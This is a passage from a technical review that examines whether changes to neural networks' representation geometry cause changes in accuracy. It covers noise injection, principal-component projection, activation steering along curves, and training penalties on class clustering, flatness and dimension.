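| 0.6 | 226.8 | 228.8 | −1.5 |

With the same T, the formula also works for a different kind of noise. Uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 has a variance of 0.083, for which the formula gives an effective dimension of 51.4, and Yadav measured 51.7. The formula has no term for the classes or for what the network learned. The rise in effective dimension reflects how much noise the experimenter added, so its correlation with accuracy shows only that adding more noise reduces accuracy more. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that four types of noise all gave strong correlations, which Yadav presents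 as evidence of a general causal relationship.

### Noise that cannot change a prediction

The structure of the readout allows a sharper test. Whether class i scores higher than class j depends on the activations h only through (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two classes' readout weights. With ten classes, at most nine of these weight differences are linearly independent. A change to h that is perpendicular to all of them therefore cannot alter any prediction, and ResNet18's 512-dimensional last hidden layer has at least 503 independent directions for such changes.

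In the example above, suppose the nine directions that vary are also the nine that the readout uses. Adding the noise only to the other 503 directions raises effective dimension from 9 to about 251 and changes no predictions. Adding it only to the nine leaves effective dimension at exactly 9 and reduces accuracy as much as the full noise did. The rise in dimension and the loss of accuracy therefore come entirely from different parts of the noise.

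The first half of this argument holds for the real network, whatever its activations look like. If Yadav had restricted the strongest noise to directions that don't affect the readout's output, the ResNet18's effective dimension would still have risen by more than 200, and its accuracy would have stayed at 86.8%.

### How far one network drives the correlation

Adding noise to the last hidden layer reduced the DenseNet's accuracy to 12.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Yadav attributes this drop to the network's dense connections, which can spread small disturbances, but all of those connections come before the point where the noise was added, and only the readout comes after it.

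A more likely explanation is that the DenseNet's activations were much smaller than the ResNet18's, so the same absolute amount of noise was much larger relative to them. Yadav gives the number of activations as 512 for all three networks, which can't be right for the DenseNet, because its effective dimension reached 676. The standard DenseNet121 has 1,024. Pure noise in 1,024 directions, measured on 2,000 images, has an effective dimension of about 677. So nearly all the variance in the DenseNet's last hidden layer was noise by then, while a substantial share of the ResNet18's was still signal.

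How much a fixed amount of noise harms accuracy depends on the scale of a network's activations, which is arbitrary. Enlarging the DenseNet's activations and shrinking its readout weights to match would make the same noise less harmful without changing any prediction made without noise. A fairer comparison would scale the noise to each network's own activations.

The two ResNets have almost no influence on the pooled correlation. Setting all their accuracy changes to zero would change it by at most about 0.02.

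The ResNet18 also shows a correlation of −0.94 over five noise levels. But two quantities that both change steadily with the noise level will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

### Projection onto principal components

Yadav's second edit lowers effective dimension by projecting the same layer's activations onto the principal directions with the most variance. Keeping 95% of the variance took 14 to 16 directions and lowered effective dimension by about 0.9 in each network. Accuracy changed by −0.04, −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points, which on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is four fewer correct answers, six fewer, and two more.

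Harsher projections did lower accuracy, and the loss came suddenly:

| Network | Effective dimension, nine directions kept | Change in accuracy (points) | Effective dimension, eight kept | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 8.09 | −0.15 | 7.37 | −2.79 |
| ResNet34 | 7.83 | −0.02 | 7.17 | −2.08 |
| DenseNet121 | 8.27 | +0.03 | 7.50 | −3.24 |

In the ResNet18, reducing the number of directions from 512 to nine lowered effective dimension by 1.69 and accuracy by 0.15 points. Removing one more direction lowered effective dimension by 0.72 and accuracy by another 2.64 points. If effective dimension determined accuracy, the first step should have lowered accuracy more than the second.

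The number of classes explains the threshold better. Ten equally spaced class means span nine directions, so the ninth helps separate the classes but a tenth adds little. This can hold approximately even if the networks haven't fully collapsed. Ten classes can also be told apart in eight dimensions, so a network trained with only eight might lose less accuracy than one that learned to use nine and then had one removed. Refitting the readout after the projection might also recover some of the loss, but Yadav doesn't describe doing this.

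### The claim of bidirectional causality

For the projection to support Yadav's claim of "bidirectional causality", accuracy would have had to rise, and it stayed the same.

The size of a change in effective dimension is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. In the ResNet18, noise that added 3.5 dimensions lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, while a projection that removed 3.3 lowered it by 5.2. Yadav also concludes that the network tolerates a reduction in dimension better than an increase, but that conclusion rests on comparing small reductions with enormous increases. The ResNet18 results don't show that low dimension is harmful in itself, since the projection deleted directions that distinguish classes and the noise was weak.

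Another problem is that higher effective dimension goes with higher accuracy across Yadav's ImageNet classifiers but with lower accuracy in the noise experiment. The paper describes a high value as "richness" in the first case and as degraded structure in the second. Even if noise did lower accuracy by raising effective dimension, that would make the positive correlation across models harder to explain.

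The projections show that these networks can discard nearly all their directions after training if they keep about nine. This helps locate the class information, but it would be true even if effective dimension had no effect on accuracy.

### Removing the directions with the most variance

Projection discards the directions with the least variance. Researchers studying language models have more often removed those with the most, because in many of these models a few directions account for much of the variance and make the representation anisotropic.

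In an early example, *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) used BERT and the similar model RoBERTa to judge how close two sentences are in meaning. They represented each sentence as the average of its word vectors and used the cosine of the angle between the two averages as the predicted similarity. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and human ratings, multiplied by 100. They subtracted the mean from the vectors, then removed the 12 directions with the most variance, out of 768.

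| Model | Unedited | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted and 12 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 54.1 | 59.7 | 69.2 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | 34.0 | 37.7 | 66.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 81.3 | 79.7 |

More than a third of the 15-point gain in pretrained BERT came from subtracting the mean, as the middle column shows. Without that control, the whole gain would appear to come from removing directions.

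Removing the dominant directions made all four representations more isotropic by Rajaee and Pilehvar's measure, but it helped the pretrained models and hurt the fine-tuned ones. Isotropy therefore had no consistent effect of its own here. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that fine-tuning concentrates task information in the dominant directions, so removing them discards useful information from the fine-tuned models but unhelpful information from the pretrained ones.

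To check this, they also removed the 700 directions with the least variance from the fine-tuned models. BERT's score fell to 82.9, a smaller loss than from removing the top 12, while RoBERTa's fell to 78.6, a larger loss. The top 12 directions therefore carried about as much useful information as the bottom 700. This fits the suggestion, although both models did worse without the bottom 700.

Geometry directly affects performance in this task because cosine similarity has no weights that could compensate for a stretched representation. The gain in the pretrained models is evidence that changing a representation can improve results. This result doesn't carry over to a classifier whose readout can learn to ignore the dominant directions.

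*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tests whether a language model's geometry suits its readout. It compares the distances between a layer's activation vectors with the directions that the unembedding matrix uses. The two matched better than they would for random directions in seven Pythia models and three models from other families. In the smaller Pythia models, with at most 1,024 activations per layer, the match in late layers faded during training while the loss kept improving. Models with at least 2,048 activations per layer kept the match throughout training.

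Xu traced the decline in alignment to a few dominant directions that had moved away from those the readout uses. Removing these dominant directions restored alignment, so the underlying structure had survived. Xu measured the edit's effect on alignment, which is a property of the geometry, and not on the accuracy of the model's predictions. The small models' loss had improved while alignment fell, so good alignment wasn't necessary for that improvement, though they might have improved more with it.

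*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) similarly reports that in ten language models, the directions with the most variance are nearly perpendicular to the direction that determines the next token.

 

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports angles of 85.4 to 87.8 degrees between the directions on open-ended prompts. These angles alone are weak evidence that training makes the directions nearly perpendicular, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are typically more than 89 degrees apart.

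### Small changes with large effects on prediction

Later in the year, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) measured how edits change the predictions themselves in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each model, Xu ranked the directions of the final hidden state by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them, then replaced a text's component along the weakest 5% with the average component over other texts. For comparison, Xu made random changes of the same length.

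The edits along the weakest directions changed the tokens' scores less than the random changes did. But on average, these edits changed the predicted probabilities and the loss on the actual next token several times as much as the random changes did.

Xu's example explains how this can happen. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might give "cup" and "glass" equal probability. Raising one score slightly and lowering the other by the same amount determines which word the model chooses. The same change to the scores of two implausible words has almost no effect. Distance is the same in both cases because it weights every word in the vocabulary equally. The weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the most plausible words.

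The edit's effect varied a lot between texts. It changed the predictions more than random changes did in only 47% to 68% of them, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

A measure of geometry that weights directions by size, such as effective dimension, can give little weight to a direction that decides the prediction. But a small singular value in the readout doesn't imply low variance in the activations. In the two layers before the final state, the weakest 5% of readout directions held between 1.5 and 6.6 times their proportional share of the variance. Neither the spectrum of the activations nor that of the readout is enough to tell which directions matter for the prediction.

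### Changing angle and overlap separately

Deleting a direction changes several geometric properties at once. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to change one property at a time. They ran images of 1 to 30 black and white dots through 12 pretrained vision networks. In each network, they found the directions along which activations vary with the number of dots and the directions along which activations vary with the proportion of white dots.

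One edit smoothly bent the activations to change the angle between these two sets of directions by up to 15 degrees either way. The other kept the average activation for each combination of number and proportion fixed and scaled the spread around it by a factor between a quarter and four. After each edit, Cho and colleagues refitted linear decoders for number and proportion.

Changing the angle had little effect on the decoders' accuracy, but more overlap between the combinations lowered it. However, when the researchers deleted one quantity's directions and kept the decoder fixed, a wider angle reduced the damage to the other quantity.

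The rescaling argument predicts the small effect of angle, because a refitted decoder can undo a linear change of angle exactly and can presumably undo most of a smooth bend.

The effect of overlap needs more caution because the edit uses the right answer. To shrink an image's activations towards the average for its own combination, the experimenter has to know which combination the image shows. If the activations were shrunk all the way, each image's would equal the average for its combination, and decoding would be perfect even if the network had barely distinguished the images. The edit shows that overlap limits decoding, but a network can't apply it to a new image. Reducing overlap during training is a different intervention because it doesn't supply the answer at test time.

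### Steering along a curve

The edits so far change the cloud of activations or remove part of it. In steering, an experimenter moves an input's activations to another location and observes how the output changes. The move is usually in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this with moving along a curve on which the activations naturally lie.

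Most of their experiments used layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. It answered simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve in three steps:

1. Reduce the activations to their 64 leading principal components.
2. Average the activations over all questions with the same correct answer. For weekdays this gives seven points.
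3. Draw a smooth curve through the points in order, using a cubic spline. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and has two ends for letters and ages.

A single coordinate u gives the position along the curve, and a function s turns it back into activations. To steer from h₀ to h₁, with t running from 0 to 1, the two methods use

- straight line: (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁
- curve: s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

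The two paths have the same start and end points. At 50 positions along each path, the researchers replaced the model's activations and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers, averaged over 16 questions.

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability tended to jump between days that aren't adjacent, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

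To quantify this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this one through the model's average output probabilities for each answer without intervention, and measured how far the steered outputs were from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when they are identical. If the natural output is certain of Wednesday and the steered output gives Wednesday only half the probability, the distance is 0.35. The distance accumulated along a path is its "energy", and lower energy means a more natural path.

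They also ran the test in reverse. They took a path along the curve of natural outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked whether these activations followed the fitted activation curve. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Task | Energy, curve | Energy, straight line | R² of activations found in the reverse test | R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
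| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve lowered the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average. The ratios are easier to interpret than the energy values themselves. If the value of 5.21 for ages were an average distance, the steered and natural outputs would hardly overlap, which seems inconsistent with the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues plot.

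The reverse test is less independent than it looks. The search covered only 32 of the 64 principal components in which the researchers had fitted the curve, so it couldn't find solutions elsewhere. It could still have returned a path unlike the curve within those 32 dimensions, but for three of the tasks the paths it returned mostly resembled the curve.

The results also held for two-dimensional surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model sequences of words produced by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, with an arbitrary word at each position, and fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one of the surface's coordinates changed the predicted position vertically and left the horizontal position almost unchanged, while moving along the other had the reverse effect.

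They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Frames decoded along the curve showed the car moving smoothly uphill, while those along the straight line showed it blurred or in an ambiguous place. The numerical evidence is weaker than the pictures because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from the distances between activations, so a close match between activations and outputs was partly built in.

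### Is the fitted curve special?

Fitting the curve requires someone to label the answers, put them in order and decide whether the ends join. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) replaced the curve with a learned map of activation space. They trained the map so that distances on it match distances between the model's output probabilities, then steered along its shortest paths.

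On the same four tasks, the learned paths had lower energy for weekdays and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but higher energy for letters and ages. The hand-fitted curve is not always the most natural path. The learned map had an advantage because it was trained on a target close to the measure of success. Even so, the comparison supports a narrower reading of the original result, in which a path works well to the extent that it passes through activations with natural outputs, and the curve is one good way to find them.

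The methods also differ in how they affect the length of the activation vector. If the seven days lie on a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 22% of the radius from the centre. Moving along that line therefore leaves the curve and weakens whatever signal distinguishes the days. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that a vector's direction carries nearly all the information about a concept, but that its length affects how stable steering is. At high steering strengths, modest increases in length made the text more fluent with little change in the intended effect. They lowered perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by a factor of up to 1.8.

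A sham path would help to separate these explanations. It could join the same two points with an arc as long as the fitted curve but bulging in a direction unrelated to the days. If the sham path gave outputs as unnatural as the straight line's, the fitted curve's particular shape would matter, not just the fact that it is curved.

### Natural outputs and accurate outputs

Steering shows that location in activation space affects behaviour. When the experimenter sets the activations directly, the outputs change accordingly, and points on the curve give more natural outputs than points off it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it supports Wurgaft and colleagues' claim that the curve has a causal role in the model's answers.

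The experiment moves an activation from one place to another within a representation that training has fixed and that the later layers have adapted to. It never changes the curve's shape, so it doesn't show that a differently shaped curve would make the model more accurate.

Naturalness is also a different outcome from accuracy. An output is natural if it resembles what the model produces without intervention, including its mistakes. Suppose the question is which day comes two days after Monday, and the experimenter moves the activations to the point for Friday. The model answers Friday with natural-looking probabilities, but the correct answer is Wednesday.

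The rescaling argument also applies here. If we stretched the activations at layer 28 tenfold along one axis of the weekday circle and inserted the inverse map before the next layer, the model would answer every question as before. The circle would become a long ellipse, and its effective dimension within its plane would fall from 2 to about 1.02. Straight lines would stay straight, and the curve would still pass through the same days in the same order, so each stretched path would produce the same outputs as before. The steering result therefore depends on the path being curved, which no invertible linear map can change, and is compatible with almost any spectrum.

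To find out whether the curve's shape affects accuracy, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models with differently shaped curves and compare how many ordinary questions each model answers correctly.

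## Training penalties on class clustering

A penalty in the training loss changes the geometry while the network is learning, so all the layers can adapt to it. Two groups have used penalties to stop activations of the same class from clustering. Han and colleagues loosened the clusters without changing accuracy, but when Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pushed same-class activations apart in *Escaping Parameter Space*, test accuracy fell almost to chance.

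### The two penalties

Both groups started from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The network converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is −log of the probability it gives the correct class.

Han and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the loss

cross-entropy − λ · Σ (V_c + V_c′) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

The sum is the clustering measure, where μ_c is the mean activation vector of class c in the last hidden layer and V_c is the spread of the class around that mean. Subtracting the sum from the training loss rewards loose clusters and class means that lie close together. The sum depends only on class means and total spreads, so it doesn't determine where the activation vectors of individual images lie.

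Göring and colleagues trained six-layer fully connected networks on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, with the loss

cross-entropy + λ · average of cos²(θ_ij)

where θ_ij is the angle between the activation vectors of images i and j. The average covers pairs of images from the same class, and the penalty applies at every hidden layer. It is zero only when every such pair is perpendicular. In a ReLU network, whose activations are never negative, this means that no neuron may be active for two images of the same digit. The penalty therefore discourages the network from learning any feature that images of a class share.

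| | Han and colleagues | Göring and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers penalised | Last hidden layer | Every hidden layer |
| λ (not on the same scale) | 0.001 | 2,500 |
| Training length | 250 epochs | 5,000 epochs |
| Runs | Three seeds | One seed for each of four activation functions |
| Training accuracy | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Test accuracy | About 78%, as without the penalty | Falls towards 10% |

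The clustering penalty worked only in a narrow range of λ. Below 0.001 it had almost no effect, and at 0.01 training became unstable, probably because the reward for bringing two class means together has no upper limit. Han and colleagues also tried the penalty with data augmentation (randomly cropped and flipped images) and a version of ResNet18 better suited to small images, which together raised accuracy to 94%. In that setup, λ = 0.001 no longer loosened the clusters. Their evidence that clustering is unnecessary therefore comes from a network whose accuracy was well below what this architecture can reach.

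The unpenalised networks may not have collapsed fully either, because Han and colleagues used no weight decay. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained networks almost 3,900 times and found that they needed weight decay to approach collapse in a realistic training time. Collapse also depended on how the optimiser applied weight decay. With AdamW, which shrinks the weights separately instead of adding weight decay to the gradient, a measure of one network's within-class spread fell by 97%, but its readout weights stayed poorly aligned with the class means. The clustering experiment may therefore have compared loose clusters with fairly tight ones, rather than with fully collapsed ones.

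### Loose clusters can keep their neighbours

The two results may differ because loose clusters can still leave each image next to others of its class, whereas the repulsion penalty breaks up those neighbourhoods.

Suppose two classes of 1,000 images each lie close to −1 and +1 on one axis, and both spread along a second axis, unrelated to class, with a variance of 1,000. The classes are very loose according to the clustering measure, but they form two long parallel lines, and more than 99% of the points have a nearest neighbour from their own class. If the same variance is instead divided equally among 500 irrelevant axes, the class means and total spreads don't change, so neither does the clustering measure, but the nearest neighbour comes from the same class only slightly more than half the time. A readout that uses only the first axis classifies every point correctly in both cases.

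The ResNet18 can therefore satisfy the clustering penalty by adding spread in the 503 or more directions that don't affect its predictions. If this is what happened, the unchanged accuracy provides little evidence about whether clustering matters in the directions that do affect them.

Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, provide some indirect evidence. Their magnitude potential measures how well a set of points X covers a location z:

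ρ(z, X) = Σ w(x) · e^(−t·d(x, z))

Here d is distance, t sets the scale, and the weights w(x) make the potential 1 at every point of X. Each image's ratio is the potential from its own class divided by the potential from the whole dataset, with the image itself left out. On CIFAR-100, images with a low ratio tended to be ones that a network classifies correctly only if it has trained on them.

Torkamani and colleagues then trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the clustering penalty, again at λ = 0.001, and computed the ratio from its output scores. The ratio followed almost the same course during training as in an unpenalised network, which is what we would expect if the extra spread lay in directions that the readout discards. But they report accuracy for neither network, so the experiment doesn't independently confirm that suppressing collapse is harmless. The networks also differed in more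 than the penalty, since the penalised one trained on 40,000 images for 250 epochs and the other on 50,000 images for 400.

A direct test would measure nearest-neighbour accuracy in networks trained with the clustering penalty. Applying each penalty to the other group's network and dataset would also help, since the two experiments differ in architecture, data and the layers they penalise.

### An error bound built from nearest neighbours

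Göring and colleagues chose their penalty to test an upper bound on a network's test error. To compute the bound, they divide the training data into five parts, or folds, and train a network on four of them. They then build a second classifier from that network's last hidden layer, which gives each image the majority label of its k nearest neighbours among the training images. The bound adds up three error rates:

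- Q1, the share of images in the held-out fold that the nearest-neighbour classifier gets wrong.
- Q2, the share of those images on which the nearest-neighbour classifier and the fold's own network disagree.
- Q3, the share of fresh, unlabelled images on which the fold's network and the network trained on all the data disagree.

If the full network misclassifies an input, either the fold's network also misclassifies it or the two networks disagree on it. If the fold's network misclassifies an input, either the nearest-neighbour classifier also misclassifies it or those two disagree on it. The full network's error is therefore at most Q1 + Q2 + Q3.

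These are rates in a sample, so Göring and colleagues replace each rate q with the largest true rate p for which

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ c

The allowance c shrinks as the number of images grows. With 10,000 held-out images, c is about 0.0017, which turns a measured rate of 5.7% into a limit of about 7.2%. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With the allowances included, the bound was 12.4%, and the network's actual test error was 4.3%.

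This bound is tight by the standards of the field, but that isn't evidence that neighbourhoods explain accuracy. The held-out labels are enough to compute the fold network's error rate, which is never more than Q1 + Q2. Adding Q3 to that error rate gives a bound at least as tight without using neighbours.

### Is nearest-neighbour accuracy a cause?

Göring and colleagues found that their penalty worsened both Q1 and test accuracy, and concluded that local class geometry is a cause of generalisation. But Q1 is itself a test error, because it measures how well a classifier built on the network's activations labels new images. If that classifier and the network disagree on 1.8% of images, their error rates differ by at most 1.8 percentage points, so Q1 is close to a restatement of the network's test error.

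However, a representation can keep good neighbourhoods while the readout makes poor use of them. When Göring and colleagues added noise to a ResNet18's weights, the network's accuracy fell to 67%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier still reached 84%. They also trained ResNet18s of different widths on partly mislabelled data. Q1 improved steadily with width, but Q2 rose sharply around the width at which the networks could just fit their training data, causing a temporary rise in test error.

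A network can also be accurate even when nearby points in its last layer often belong to different classes. Variation that the readout ignores can reduce nearest-neighbour accuracy almost to chance, as in the example with 500 irrelevant axes.

The repulsion penalty acts on the training activations, and both Q1 and test accuracy are outcomes of that change. The experiment is good evidence that a network can't generalise well under this penalty. It doesn't show that the loss of neighbourhoods is the reason, because the penalty has at least three other effects:

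- **Narrow margins.** Perpendicular vectors largely cancel when averaged. The mean of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.1, so two such classes have means at most 0.2 apart. On average, their points can then lie no more than 0.1 from a boundary between them.
- **Sensitivity to small differences.** Two nearly identical pictures of a 7 have to produce perpendicular activations, so the network has to respond strongly to details that are irrelevant to the digit.
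- **Sheer strength.** Random directions in a layer of 1,024 neurons have an average squared cosine of about 0.001. With λ = 2,500, even this adds at least 2.4 to the loss if it holds in every layer, slightly more than the cross-entropy of guessing among ten classes.

Göring and colleagues report no sham penalty. The easiest one to build would apply the same formula to pairs of images from different classes, but classifiers tend to separate such images anyway, so the penalty would barely constrain the network.

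A better sham penalty would randomly assign the training images to ten fixed groups and push apart the images within each group, with λ set so that its gradient is as large as the original penalty's. The network would still have to separate some similar images, but each image could stay close to images of its own class in the other nine groups. If test accuracy still collapsed, the cause would be the forced separation of similar images. If test accuracy stayed high at the same training loss, there would be much stronger evidence that accuracy depends on class neighbourhoods.

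### Relative flatness

Han and colleagues argue that generalisation depends on flatness instead of collapse. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly change the training loss. Ordinary measures of flatness change when someone enlarges the activations and shrinks the next layer's weights to match, so they use relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the weights:

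κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · Tr(H_s,s′)

The sum runs over all pairs of rows w_s and w_s′ of the readout's weight matrix. H_s,s′ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those two rows, and Tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. A low κ means a flat solution.

In practice they compute a simpler upper bound, which for one image is

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σ p_c²)

where W is the readout's weight matrix, h is the activation vector, and p_c is the probability the network gives class c. The last factor measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the network is certain and 0.9 when it gives ten classes equal probability.

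This version still depends on the scale of individual neurons. If one class's readout weights and the activations are both (1, 1), the product of their squared lengths is 4. Multiplying the first activation by ten and dividing its weight by ten raises the product to about 102 without changing the score.

**From collapse to flatness.** Han and colleagues prove that neural collapse leads to a low κ as training continues. Under full collapse with k classes, every class mean lies at the same distance M from the overall mean, and each class's readout weights equal its centred mean multiplied by a common factor a. The correct class's score then exceeds every other score by

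gap = a · M² · k/(k − 1)

The network's uncertainty shrinks roughly as e^(−gap), while the squared size of the weights grows only as a². This gives

κ ≤ a² · k³ · M⁴ · e^(−gap) / (1 + (k − 1) · e^(−gap))²

With ten classes and M = 1, the limit is about 90 when a is 5 but below 0.0001 when a is 20. Further training on cross-entropy increases a, because higher confidence lowers the loss.

The flatness comes from this growing confidence. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a collapsed network can still be sharp if a is small. Enlarging the readout weights also eventually lowers κ in any network that classifies all its training images correctly, even one that has memorised random labels, so flatness can't be sufficient for generalisation. Their theory also requires the training activations to be representative of those for new inputs, and in their grokking runs the activations became more representative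 only as validation accuracy began to rise.

Han and colleagues tested whether flatness is necessary by subtracting λκ from the loss, which rewards sharpness. With λ = 0.01, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 still reached nearly 100% training accuracy, but its validation accuracy was about 60%, compared with 78% without the penalty. Accuracy also fell from about 43% to 38% for a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, and from about 44% to 38% for a small language model that rated the sentiment of sentences.

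When they removed the penalty halfway through training, accuracy recovered to the normal level. But they also introduced weight decay, stopped normalising the activations and raised the learning rate by a factor of three to ten, depending on the network. These changes may explain part of the recovery.

Han and colleagues explain that the penalty also conflicts with fitting the training data, because cross-entropy rewards confident predictions and κ is high only when predictions are uncertain. They explain that a weak penalty soon stops having any effect, while a strong one makes the weights grow until training fails. To keep training stable, they fixed the length of the activation vector at 1 and capped the length of the readout's weights at 50 for the ResNet18 and 150 for the vision transformer.

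With those caps, the measure can't exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250 for the ResNet18, and the penalised network reached 2,210. For the vision transformer, which had 100 classes, the limit was 150² × 0.99 = 22,275, and the network reached 22,213. Both networks must therefore have given all the classes fairly similar probabilities. The ResNet18's value corresponds to a probability of only about 22% for the correct class, or about 42% if the reported measure uses the same softened probabilities as the penalty. Training accuracy can still be nearly perfect, because the correct class only needs the highest probability, but the training cross-entropy is far from zero. This poorer fit, rather than sharpness, could explain the lower validation accuracy.

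In another run by Han and colleagues, with λ = 0.001, κ stayed high but validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%. This is evidence against low κ being necessary for high accuracy. They also observe that a penalty of intermediate strength can produce a sharp solution without much loss of accuracy.

### Tightening the clusters

If clustering improves accuracy, a penalty that tightens clusters should help. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) tested one on 100 ImageNet classes, while the network repeatedly selected which images to have labelled next. The penalty uses the logarithm of the ratio of within-class spread to between-class spread. It acts only while this quantity is above a target set at 90% of the starting ratio, so it pushes toward moderately tighter clusters, not full collapse. A second term is meant to keep the class means from moving closer to each other.

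With labels for 60% of the images, the penalised ResNet50 reached 73.4% accuracy, 1.7 percentage points more than the same procedure without the penalty. The gain for a ResNet18 was 1.8 points. Both results come from ten seeds and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In these runs, the penalty's strength adjusted automatically to the measured clustering, but a well-chosen constant strength did slightly better on average.

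This supports the improvement claim in one setting, but the gain may not come from clustering. The constant-strength runs also target clustering, so they test whether adjusting the penalty helps but are not a sham control. The penalty also changes the network's predictions, which the network uses to select its next images, so some of the gain could come from better image selection.

The result is also consistent with the finding that accurate networks can have loose clusters. Tight clustering could improve accuracy without being necessary for it, and a gain of under two points could be hard to see in accuracy curves averaged over three seeds.

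### New classes and unfamiliar inputs

Collapse may matter more for tasks the network didn't train on. If every image of a dog produces identical activations, no readout can distinguish breeds. In 2022, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran argued that collapse should be measured on test images as well as training images, and found that networks with strong collapse on test images transferred worse to related tasks.

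The same tightness can help a network detect images that belong to none of its classes. Compact clusters leave empty space between them, and an unfamiliar image is more likely to land there. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77), but a new classifier trained on their activations was less accurate on new classes (correlation −0.60). Later layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways, so these correlations alone don't show that collapse is responsible.

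Harun and colleagues then built a network that separates the two jobs. A fixed set of equally spaced directions encourages collapse near the output, where they detect unfamiliar images. Earlier, in the layers they use for transfer, they discourage collapse by adding

−(1/N) · Σ log(distance from each activation vector to its nearest neighbour)

to the loss, where N is the number of images in the batch and every vector has length 1. They report good results on both tasks.

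This penalty also pushes neighbours apart, but it ignores class and doesn't require activations to be perpendicular. Its success on transfer suggests that repulsion between neighbours isn't harmful in itself, although comparing it with the SVHN experiment would require the same network, data and penalty strength.

Earlier studies disagree on whether collapse harms transfer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Galanti and colleagues in which collapse improved it. Collapse can help if new classes also form tight, separate clusters, because a readout can then learn them from a few examples, as Sorscher and colleagues' formula for few-shot learning predicts. But if collapse merges the new classes, it harms transfer by removing the information that distinguishes them.

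Partial collapse lies between these cases, because a new linear readout can amplify the small differences that survive. Training the readout to do this requires enough labelled images, so partial collapse should do the most harm when the new classes have few labelled examples.

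## Training penalties on the number and evenness of dimensions

A penalty on the spectrum needs no labels, unlike a penalty on class clustering, because it only changes how many directions the activations fill or how evenly they fill them. Researchers have tried such penalties on networks that grok, on pretrained language models, and on networks that learn from unlabelled images. Some of these experiments favour lower dimension and others higher, and most lack a sham penalty.

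### A dimension penalty that speeds up grokking

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, penalised all the variance beyond a representation's leading k directions. If a hidden layer has n activations and the spectrum μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μₙ, the training loss is

task loss + λ(t) · Σ (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + … + μₙ)

where the outer sum runs over the hidden layers. For the spectrum 4, 1, 1 and a target of k = 2, the layer's penalty is 1, because variance in the first two directions costs nothing. The strength λ(t) is zero for the first 2,000 steps, which gives the network time to fit its training data. It then rises smoothly along a cosine curve, in most runs to 1 over 333 steps.

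The main task was addition modulo 97, and the networks trained on 30% of the 9,409 possible sums. Kazanskii counted a network as having grokked once its test accuracy stayed above 99.9% of its training accuracy for 100 steps. This strict criterion allows at most six mistakes on the 6,587 test sums.

| Network and task | Thousands of steps to grok, no penalty | Thousands of steps, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
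| Feed-forward, addition | 362.1 ± 111.0 | 6.9 ± 1.6 |
| Feed-forward, division | 330.9 ± 100.9 | 8.4 ± 5.0 |
| Feed-forward, combining permutations | 300.2 ± 207.0 | 12.8 |
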